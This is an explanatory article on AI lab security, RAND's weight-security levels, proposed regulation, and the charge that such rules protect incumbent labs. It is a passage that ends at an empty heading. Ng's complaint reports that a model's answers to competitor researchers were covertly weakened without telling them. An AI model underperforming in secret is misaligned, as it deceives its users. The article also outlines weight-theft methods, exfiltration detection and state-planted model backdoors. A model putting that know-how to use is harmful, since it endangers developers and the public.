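# AI lab security advocacy and the charge that it protects incumbents and closed models

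## What is lab security, and what do its advocates ask for?

Lab security is the protection of an AI developer's model weights, code and training systems against theft and tampering by outsiders or the developer's own staff. A "lab" here is a company that trains the most capable, or "frontier", AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Researchers at policy institutes, some of these companies and a number of legislators want laws requiring this protection. Their critics, many of whom build or use models that anyone can download, suspect that the demand also benefits the companies making it, because a large firm can afford to comply with a rule that would put a small one out of business.

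### Weights, and what a thief gets

A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, using a great deal of computing power, until the program performs well. A frontier model's weights fill a file of a few terabytes, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard work on the subject, starts from how little a thief needs besides the weights. Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote it for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in the United States. One further requirement is computing power to run the model, which they put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves. For comparison, the report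 cites reports that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These prices are old by now, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one.

Someone who steals a model also escapes the developer's supervision, because the developer can watch for misuse and refuse requests only on machines it controls. This makes a stolen copy somewhat more useful to a criminal than the original. But the thief still needs chips to serve the model to many users, and does not get the staff and methods that the developer will use to build its next model.

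RAND concentrated on weights partly for practical reasons. Developers have less control over architectures, which an engineer can memorize, and over training data, which come largely from public sources or commercial sellers. Weights are terabytes of numbers, which are harder to move unnoticed, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, while developers of closed models keep the weights and let others use the model through a service. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), Microsoft and NVIDIA warned in a joint paper that whoever holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, so the provider's safeguards no longer bind every user. They also wrote that openness alone does not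 determine how risky a system is. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, likewise treats the provider's loss of control as the premise from which any attempt to regulate published weights must begin.

Lab security concerns closed models, and open-weight models only until they are released. RAND left published models out of its study because guarding one copy achieves nothing when anybody can download another. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the subject, also discussed only closed weights and called open ones "a whole other situation". But theft and publication both put the weights outside the developer's control, and RAND added that the decision to publish should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it. This is one way an argument about theft becomes an argument about open release.

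### RAND's five levels

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people to find out what it would take to keep weights safe. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and four more had previously worked at such organisations; the rest came from government, the information security industry and the study of insider threats. This mix is unsurprising, because few people outside the companies have had to guard frontier weights, but it is relevant to concerns about industry influence on security policy.

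The team then listed 38 ways of stealing weights. Some are ordinary, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others are much less so, such as bribery, armed break-ins, and reading the electromagnetic signals that leak from equipment. With the experts' help, they estimated how feasible each method would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, for each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. Each of the five security levels corresponds to one of these classes, and a system is at a given level if it can probably stop attackers of that class.

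| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures typical of the level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights on servers only, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant access to weights; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
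| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; eight independent layers |

SL3 is the first level at which the defender has to assume that the attacker may already be inside. Because people can run a model without seeing its weights, the characteristic measure is a software interface that lets authorised staff use the model but makes copying it difficult. Sensitive operations can also require more than one person's consent. At SL4 the defender stops trusting software for the most critical protections and builds them into hardware. For example, a physical cap on outgoing data would slow the theft of a model's weights, which take up terabytes, even if every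 other defence had failed. SL5 adds protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security agencies.

The lower levels seem solid, since the experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they agreed less about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about measures that would slow research, including a proposal to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. "Securing AI Model Weights" describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A legislature that wrote SL4 or SL5 into law would be making a contested estimate mandatory, and the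 cost rises steeply with each level.

### The scale since 2024

Companies adopted the vocabulary quickly but loosely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind ties the protection of its models to the goals of RAND's security levels, not to RAND's list of concrete measures. The company plans SL2 for models that could give significant help with certain weapons of mass destruction or with cyberattacks. For cyber capabilities, it reasons that defenders could adapt after a theft, so higher security would probably not justify the harm to innovation. It recommends SL4 for models that could automate AI research, but only if the frontier field as a whole adopts it. This condition is relevant to the dispute about incumbents because it shows a leading company declining to bear the burden of strong security alone.

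Engineers have used the levels as targets. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) aims to move a system from SL3 to SL4 by checking a model's outputs for smuggled data, so that a covert theft would take days or years instead of minutes or hours. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes facilities for running models (inference) in which some connections can physically carry data in only one direction. The report says that proven technology is enough to build these facilities now, but that their limits on connectivity and software rule out most ordinary uses. It recommends them for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects.

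The most detailed attempt to specify the top level is a preliminary draft from March 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. It is designed for an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The design starts with a network that has no outside connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" run only tested and signed code, and a bandwidth limit is meant to keep the weights in even if everything else fails. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft lists this among its open questions, along with whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help.

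Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. They are mainly thinking of a lab close to fully automating AI research. They acknowledge security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, though they caution that being listed does not imply endorsement. So people at the labs that would have to meet such a standard are helping to write it. This is common in technical standards because outsiders rarely know enough to write them, but it is also what a critic of industry influence would expect.

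Proposals for protection now also cover the techniques and know-how that make models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report from July (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the method to these, lists 44 ways of stealing them and proposes five matching security levels. Because know-how can leak through a short conversation, the higher levels restrict what researchers may tell each other, and may extend to remote work and travel. Each organisation decides which insights deserve this protection. The wider scope changes the argument somewhat. Stolen weights could put a dangerous capability straight into a criminal's hands, whereas the main effect of a stolen insight may be that a company loses its lead. In that case, the public's reason for secrecy is harder to distinguish from the company's own.

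### What advocates want governments to require

The fullest recent proposal from a company comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic (2026), in its *Advanced AI Framework* of June, set out duties that it wants governments, above all the US federal government, to place on developers above certain thresholds of computing power and of revenue or spending. Quartz reported that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay the same day which called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI". Security is one part of the package, and the section asks for the following:

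- Each covered developer must maintain a security programme for its weights, for the infrastructure on which it trains and runs models, for its partners' access and for its internal development processes. The programme must withstand outsiders and insiders, on a scale that fits the consequences of a compromise.
- The developer must describe the programme in general terms in a public document and give a government agency the details on request.
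- It must commission or conduct regular penetration tests, in which friendly experts try to break in, and tell the agency what categories of weakness they found and how far the repairs have got.
- Government should create channels through which developers report distillation attacks to the agency and to each other. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another.
- Independent evaluators and other outsiders with privileged access to a model must protect it to a standard that matches the sensitivity of that access.

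Elsewhere in the framework, Anthropic counts the theft of model weights as a critical incident, which a developer would have to report within 15 days of discovery.

These demands are fairly loose for a company accused of trying to burden its rivals with heavy security costs. Anthropic names no RAND level and prescribes no particular measure. A developer would risk penalties for misrepresenting its compliance or hiding a theft, but the framework's general list of failures that draw civil penalties covers missing evaluations, unpublished safety frameworks and unreported incidents, not weak security programmes. This looseness might let a small developer get by with modest protection if its models are less dangerous, but it also leaves a large one plenty of room to decide for itself what is adequate.

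Anthropic did not invent the duty either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares nine frameworks for frontier AI up to June 2026, including six state bills and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. All but one include security measures. The exception is an earlier proposal by Anthropic for a transparency law, and CSIS found the omission surprising. Legislators were writing security duties into bills while Anthropic's proposal left them out.

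Some advocates, such as Nevo, do not sell AI models. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo gives two reasons why companies will protect themselves less than society needs. One is that much of the harm falls on others. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer loses no profit in peacetime. The other is that a company that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that do not. Nevo points to the companies' published commitments at the time, including DeepMind's plan to apply only SL2 to models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

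The first reason holds no matter who gives it. The second is harder to judge, because a company that sincerely wanted to afford better security and a company that wanted to burden its rivals would both ask for a rule that binds everyone. The difference lies in the content of the rule, and Nevo's requests don't look like a plan to protect market leaders. Nevo asks the government to do most of the work by funding research on secure hardware, building prototype facilities, sharing intelligence about threats, and having its own agencies attack AI systems in quarterly exercises. Like the SL5 Task Force, Nevo wants to have the tools ready. Nevo leaves open whether the law should later require companies to use them, reward those that do, or let companies choose. Publicly funded tools could also help a smaller developer if it gets access to them.

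Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) go further in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published in Just Security, a journal of law and policy. They argue that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies' business judgment. This is the most demanding version of the case for lab security, and adopting it would also bring the government and the leading companies closest together.

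### Three kinds of rule

Most of the discussion above is about protecting unpublished weights. In public debate, "security" covers more than that, and much of the dispute over incumbents comes from treating different rules as if they were the same.

A *security rule* is a legal duty to protect unpublished weights and the systems that hold them. Illinois has enacted one in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which will require large frontier developers to adopt safeguards against weight theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027 (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). Complying with such a rule costs money, but the rule does not stop anyone from releasing a model, and once a developer publishes a model's weights, it has nothing left to guard in that model.

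A *release rule* is a test, licence or limit that applies before a developer deploys or publishes a model. Anthropic's framework gives an example outside its security section. As one of several enforcement options, it suggests that an agency might bar a developer from deploying more covered models until it corrects a violation, such as a missing evaluation or a significant remaining risk of catastrophe. In extreme cases, the agency could also require limits on models already in use. A closed developer can comply with such an order by changing its service, but a developer that has published its weights cannot recall the copies, so such a rule affects open-weight models in a way that a duty to guard servers does not.

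An *anti-copying rule* is a measure against distillation of a company's models, or against models thought to be the product of it. In distillation, someone sends questions to a model, often as an ordinary customer might, and trains another model on the answers. The original weights never leave the developer's machines, so secure storage and staff vetting do little to prevent it, and the developer has to watch accounts and limit queries instead. Whether a given case is espionage or hard competition is fiercely disputed. In October 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives, Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*, the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to work with industry on a definition of distillation attacks and voluntary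 standards for detecting and preventing them.

Advocates and critics often discuss weight theft, distillation and open release together, and the advocates' own documents encourage this. RAND's team included distillation among its 38 ways of stealing weights, and described its subject as "theft, copying, or mimicry". Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that SL5 should protect, because a rival could distil from them. Anthropic asks for reports of distillation under the heading of security. There is a technical case for grouping distillation with theft, since an attacker who fails to steal the weights may settle for imitating the model. But discussing these subjects together means that support for protecting weights from theft can be mistaken for support for restrictions on copying, and that critics who object to limits on open release also criticize the protections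 against theft.

Critics state their objection in two terms from economics. *Regulatory capture* is regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. A *barrier to entry* is a cost that makes it harder for a new competitor to enter the market. Either can exist without the other. Hygiene rules make it more expensive to open a restaurant even if no one has captured the inspectors, and a standard that lets the leading firms certify themselves could serve those firms very well while costing a newcomer almost nothing. The barrier depends on the kind of rule. A security rule makes the newcomer pay for guards and engineers. A release rule makes it pay for tests, accept delay and risk a refusal. An anti-copying rule removes one of the cheaper ways of catching up.

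## Who says these demands protect incumbents, and what exactly is the charge?

The accusation of regulatory capture is older than most of the proposals described above, and critics first made it against plans to regulate AI in general. In their best-known statements, they attack licences, tests and approval procedures for new models. They rarely mention the protection of unpublished weights, so it isn't obvious whether the accusation also fits a security rule.

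### From LeCun to the "safety cartel"

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the charge in the autumn of 2023, shortly before the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he told the Financial Times that regulating AI research and development could lead to regulatory capture under the guise of safety. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes an X thread in which LeCun named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and accused them of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He proposed making AI platforms open source. Meta was publishing its Llama models at the time, so he was also recommending his employer's strategy. LeCun was talking about AI development as a whole, and only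 later extended the accusation to an Anthropic report on AI-assisted espionage.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI, focused his criticism on Anthropic. On a podcast in May 2025, he granted that job losses and an uncontrollable superintelligence were "legitimate things to worry about", but he thought Anthropic's warnings were "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for" and suspected an agenda. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article sympathetic to Sacks, includes these remarks. In October 2025, he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups, in a post reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder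 of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team, made a different complaint in mid-2026. Anthropic had restricted the use of its Fable 5 model for building competing language models, and at first it had weakened the model's answers to people doing such research without telling them. Ng accepted limits on hacking and bioweapons but argued that Anthropic was using safety to hinder potential competitors. He was criticizing how the company treated its own customers, under a policy that no law required.

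The most detailed version of the charge came in July, when Provos (2026) argued in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* that safety becomes a moat, a lasting protection against competitors, when the law makes an incumbent's existing safety apparatus a condition of deployment. Anthropic already pays for safety teams, lawyers, evaluators and lobbyists, so a law that requires them turns Anthropic's overhead into an obstacle for others. Provos acknowledges that the thresholds in Anthropic's framework spare small labs. But a well-funded challenger crosses them just as it becomes a credible threat, and a threshold based on spending can apply to a company that has no revenue yet.

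Provos, a security engineer, objects to the evaluation and release parts of the framework but strongly favours better security. The controls he recommends include blocking outgoing connections by default, which resembles RAND's cap on outgoing data. However, his advice is for organisations that attackers with AI might target, not specifically for AI labs.

Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, made several versions of the charge in 2026. In July he criticised anti-copying measures, saying that labelling Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem" (*David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition*, 2026). In August he attacked the idea of a regulator that tests and approves models before release, calling it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices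 where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker quotes his prediction that it would become "pure regulatory capture".

By September the argument had moved to the pace of development. Amodei had proposed that the leading companies slow down together, with outside evaluators in their offices and some government help because of antitrust law. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints Sacks's reply, which said that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" and could slow down without anyone's permission. He told them to stop pretending that they needed to suspend antitrust law to "form a cartel". If they made regulation a condition of slowing down, he wrote, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture".

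Amodei's main reply, according to Kahn (2026), *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, was that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue or training costs, and to rules that apply only to the most capable models.

Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, took a milder position that autumn. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he called many of the views about AI safety "very genuinely held" but warned against letting the companies "basically form a safety cartel". He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable because they lack large moats. Von Thun also comes closest to discussing lab security, and he favors a legal duty. He points to the European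 Union's AI Act as a model for independent rules, and the act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to take cybersecurity measures. He objects to companies deciding what counts as safe, so a security rule that public authorities wrote and enforced would largely meet his objection.

### The economics behind the charge

Critics often cite regulatory capture as if it were a law of politics. The idea goes back to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase. Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which officials then design and operate mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over entry by new rivals, measures against substitute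 products, and help in fixing prices.

Critics of AI rules usually have control over entry in mind. Stigler's best-known case is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let a new airline onto the main US routes since its creation in 1938. A duty to guard weights amounts to an entry permit only if an agency has to approve a developer's security before it may train or deploy a model. A release licence is closer to the airline case. Measures against substitutes are also relevant, since open-weight models are a substitute for closed ones, roughly as margarine was for butter in Stigler's example.

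Stigler argued that industries usually prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy. Nevo's requests for publicly funded research and facilities are closer to subsidies, so by Stigler's logic they would not be a cartel's first choice.

Stigler's study of truck weights shows how public and private reasons can mix in one rule. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. States also had a legitimate reason for limits, because heavy trucks damaged roads. Stigler compared the limits across states and found them looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried freight over longer distances (and so faced less competition from trucks), and where the roads were better. For AI, this suggests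 reading a security rule's thresholds and exemptions before guessing at anyone's motives.

The theory has limits that the popular version leaves out. Stigler noted that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas worth 11.4 percent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 percent. So the exemptions Amodei cites are ordinary politics and don't show that the large companies lacked influence over the rest of a bill. Stigler also tested his theory on occupational licensing and conceded that the results were "not robust". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first being that he "overclaims".

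Stigler explains why an industry might want regulation, but the charge about AI is mostly that some firms in an industry want it at the expense of others. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when this is profitable. Their model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small firms, which sell whatever is profitable at that price. The dominant firm can raise every firm's costs, for example through a mandatory standard. When the small firms' costs rise, they sell less, and the dominant firm can then charge more for the same output. The strategy is profitable if this increase in price exceeds the increase in the dominant firm's own average cost.

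Suppose a rule adds $1 to the cost of each unit the small firms sell and 20 cents to the dominant firm's. If customers will pay almost anything, the price rises by the full dollar and the dominant firm gains 80 cents on every unit after covering its own added cost. If customers leave at the slightest increase, it gains nothing. Salop and Scheffman therefore ask whether the dominant firm profits from such a strategy, whether rivals suffer, and whether consumers lose.

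A security rule fits this model imperfectly because much of the cost of security is fixed. A developer needs guards, engineers and hardened servers whether it has a thousand customers or a million. A fixed cost is a greater burden on a small firm, but it doesn't make the next sale more expensive, so a small firm that stays in business has no new reason to raise prices. The dominant firm gains only if rivals leave or never enter. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional literature concentrated on variable costs, so the standard result does not carry over directly to a security rule.

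A rule that covers only the largest developers raises their costs but not those of smaller competitors, which is the reverse of the strategy. A rule that cannot reach foreign developers has the same effect. According to Provos, a million input tokens cost $1.40 on GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $10 on Anthropic's Fable 5, while a million output tokens cost $4.40 and $50. That alternative limits how far an American company can raise its prices. A company that wanted a security rule to protect its profits would probably also need a way to keep such models out, so the dispute over open weights matters more to the charge than the cost of guarding servers.

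The strength of the charge also depends on how strict the rule is. Salop and Scheffman's standard costs the dominant firm almost nothing, and a security rule would do the same only if it required what the leading labs already do. SL5 would be expensive for those labs too, because isolated networks would disrupt the companies with the most customers and the largest training runs. A rule would be most suspicious if it were set exactly at the level that the leaders have reached and others have not.

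Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, also from 1983, explains how such a rule could find support. Yandle reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, expecting to teach the regulators economics. He was surprised to find that many already knew it, and that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He explains this with the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they removed legal competition. He concluded that industry can obtain protection from competitors through a measure that the public sees only as serving the public interest.

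Applied to lab security, the Baptists would be researchers such as Nevo, who do not sell models, and the bootleggers would be companies whose lead the rule protects. The analogy is loose, because an AI company can be both. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the companies calling for a slower pace have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety". Yandle's theory also has no bearing on whether the Baptists were right about alcohol. Two other points in his article fit better. Regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easy to enforce, which would favour one security standard for developers of every size. He also recalls that London's weavers secured a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth to have the London dimensions. A national standard for lab security copied from the practices of two or three companies would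 work in much the same way.

### Four claims

The charge, as critics apply it to lab security, combines four largely independent claims.

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is exaggerated | Investigators outside the companies find few attempts at theft, or stolen weights would add little to what anyone can download | Governments or independent investigators confirm thefts or serious attempts on models well ahead of the open ones |
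| Compliance costs shut out smaller developers | Developers drop projects, sell up or stay below a threshold because of security costs | The rules cover only companies that can easily pay, or smaller ones comply cheaply through shared tools |
| The argument for guarding weights becomes an argument against publishing them | Legislators or agencies cite the danger of theft when they restrict open release | Security laws leave publication alone, and their supporters defend open release |
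| The leading companies write the rules | Wording passes from company proposals into law, at the level of security the companies already have | Laws contain duties that the companies opposed or left out, and people without ties to them set the standard |

Critics usually support the claim of exaggeration with examples that have little to do with theft. In 2025 Sacks cited unemployment, superintelligence and biological weapons, but a company that exaggerates those risks could still be right about espionage. Provos's evidence is more relevant. He reports that he used older Anthropic models and the open-weight GLM 5.1 to reproduce the kind of software vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented as a turning point for its Mythos Preview model. If so, a thief would gain less from the Mythos weights than Anthropic's warnings imply, at least for finding vulnerabilities. But these are one engineer's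 experiments with software he wrote himself, and they don't show whether anyone is trying to steal weights. That is hard to tell from public evidence. Successful thieves have every reason to keep quiet, so a short list of known thefts is weak evidence that the threat is small.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit and a startup cannot. The column contrasts this cost with liability for damage, which grows with what a product does. Security spending is also a fixed cost, but that alone doesn't establish a barrier to entry. Kahn grants that big restaurant chains probably comply with food safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, but observes that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to regulation, since opening a restaurant takes far less capital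 than training a frontier model and the market has room for thousands of restaurants. Frontier AI has few competitors, so losing even one or two could matter.

The claim about publication is partly a matter of logic, since theft and publication both put weights beyond the developer's control. Accepting that a given model must be protected from theft therefore goes some way towards accepting a limit on its release. But this holds only for models dangerous enough to need guarding, and it doesn't follow that security advocates set out to restrict open models. According to Kahn, Amodei thinks rules should leave room for open-weight models and address the specific risks they bring. Critics fear that rules addressing those risks will end up leaving no room for open models, a worry behind the July 2026 open letter on open-weight models.

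Influence over the rules is the easiest of the four to suspect and perhaps the hardest to measure. Sacks argues that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and that Amodei suggested as an evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Provos notes that Anthropic's February 2026 safety policy separated the safeguards it would adopt alone from those it thinks need collective action, and that Anthropic's federal framework would supply the collective enforcement. But taking part in the discussion does not show that Anthropic controls the outcome. The state bills that CSIS compared went further on security duties than Anthropic's transparency proposal, so the legislators were not copying the company. Stronger evidence would be a legislature adopting a company's wording over the objections of independent experts, or a security standard that closely matched what one company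 had already built.

### Pretext, or sincere advocacy with side effects

The charge also has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, security is a pretext for regulation that would hold back rivals, and the companies either do not believe their own warnings or would not act on them. Sacks's remarks about fear-mongering and blackmail of the public lean toward this version, although he has never denied that some of the risks are real. In the weak version, the advocates are sincere, but the rules they ask for still harm competition. Von Thun holds something like this view. Provos's case does not depend on motives, since he writes that a release gate protects high prices "whatever mix of safety conviction and commercial interest produced it".

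These versions require different evidence. Yew and Judge (2025) observe in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that whether an argument is a pretext can depend on intentions, whereas framing, which emphasizes some facts over others, can mislead even when a technology does protect people. To establish the strong version, a critic would need evidence such as internal documents or a company's neglect of the strong security it demanded from others. The weak version requires only the text of a rule and an estimate of its effects, and outsiders can check both.

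Yew and Judge make nearly the opposite accusation to Sacks's. They argue that companies can use safety evaluations, alignment techniques and even open-source releases to steer governments away from binding law and towards voluntary standards. One example they give is Amodei's 2024 letter on a California bill, in which he argued that the young science of evaluation was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Two years later Anthropic was asking for binding rules. A critic can describe both positions as capture, since a company may oppose a rule it dislikes and then propose one that suits it. But if asking for regulation and resisting it both count as proof, nothing the company does could refute the charge, so it is more useful to ask what a particular rule would do.

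A rule isn't necessarily a mistake even if the weak version of the charge is well founded. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises how Sam Peltzman revised Stigler's theory along these lines. Requiring proof that new drugs are safe and effective may well benefit patients on balance, even though large companies can bear the cost far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close. Salop and Scheffman's model counts only the gains and losses of firms and their customers. Much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people, so a rule could raise prices in the AI market and still be worth having.

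If security is a pretext, legislators should discount the companies' warnings and look for evidence elsewhere. If the advocacy is sincere but has real side effects, they can keep the duty and change its design, for example by exempting developers whose models pose little danger or paying for tools that smaller companies can use.

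## Is the theft threat real, or exaggerated to win regulation?

Evidence of attacks on AI companies comes mainly from the companies themselves, so a sceptic will want independent evidence. A court has examined one theft in detail. Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, copied confidential files from its network to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding had meanwhile begun talks with one Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document proposing to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google identification card while he was in China, so that he would seem to be at the office.

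None of the reported charges involves model weights. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. They could help a rival build a better machine for training models, but not run Google's models. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which makes much of the loss commercial. Still, Ding copied files for almost a year while employed at a company with far more security staff than most AI developers have. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders like him.

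It is less clear whether the Chinese state had any part in the theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the theft as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, he thought the evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft. But he upheld the trade-secret convictions, and in September he sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months.

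The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal (AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October the State Department imposed sanctions, which do not require a jury's approval, on Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One of them, the startup incubator MiraclePlus, denies having invested in Zhisuan (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*). China's commerce ministry says the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen secrets.

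The best-documented case so far supports moderate rules better than extreme ones. It is a good reason to limit what one employee can copy and to watch for unusual transfers. It provides little evidence about whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5, which are meant to protect against state operations far more capable than a single engineer with a cloud account.

### Has a state stolen a model's weights?

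No government or company appears to have confirmed publicly that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The known incidents at AI companies fall short of that. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of staff discussions, apparently without reaching the systems that hold the models. The same year, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model on a public message board about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers, so the leak didn't require breaking into Meta.

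Officials have issued many warnings, but mostly about threats other than the theft of model weights. In April 2026 House staff discussed a White House memo that accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil and copy American models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since made the same accusation against Alibaba and several other Chinese companies. But distillation does not involve stealing weights. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier models would transform hacking and defence within months. That warning, quoted in Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026), concerns what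 hackers can do with models. At a U.S. House hearing in December 2025, one subcommittee chairman called the theft of intellectual property a decades-old Chinese campaign, but his opening statement cited no theft from an AI lab.

This gap in the evidence doesn't show that the labs are safe. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the company may never notice. A company that does notice may keep quiet. OpenAI told its staff about the forum intrusion, but the public learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. Intelligence agencies may know of thefts that they can't reveal without exposing their sources. But these reasons for doubt would apply equally if nobody had ever stolen anything, so they can't establish a threat by themselves.

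The case for strong weight security is mostly a forecast. RAND based its security levels on experts' estimates, not on a count of past thefts. The forecast is plausible, since states have stolen valuable commercial secrets before and model weights are becoming more valuable. But critics can fairly ask for better evidence. Anthropic's framework would help by requiring companies to report thefts, so that a government could at least count the cases the companies know about.

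### The espionage campaign of 2025

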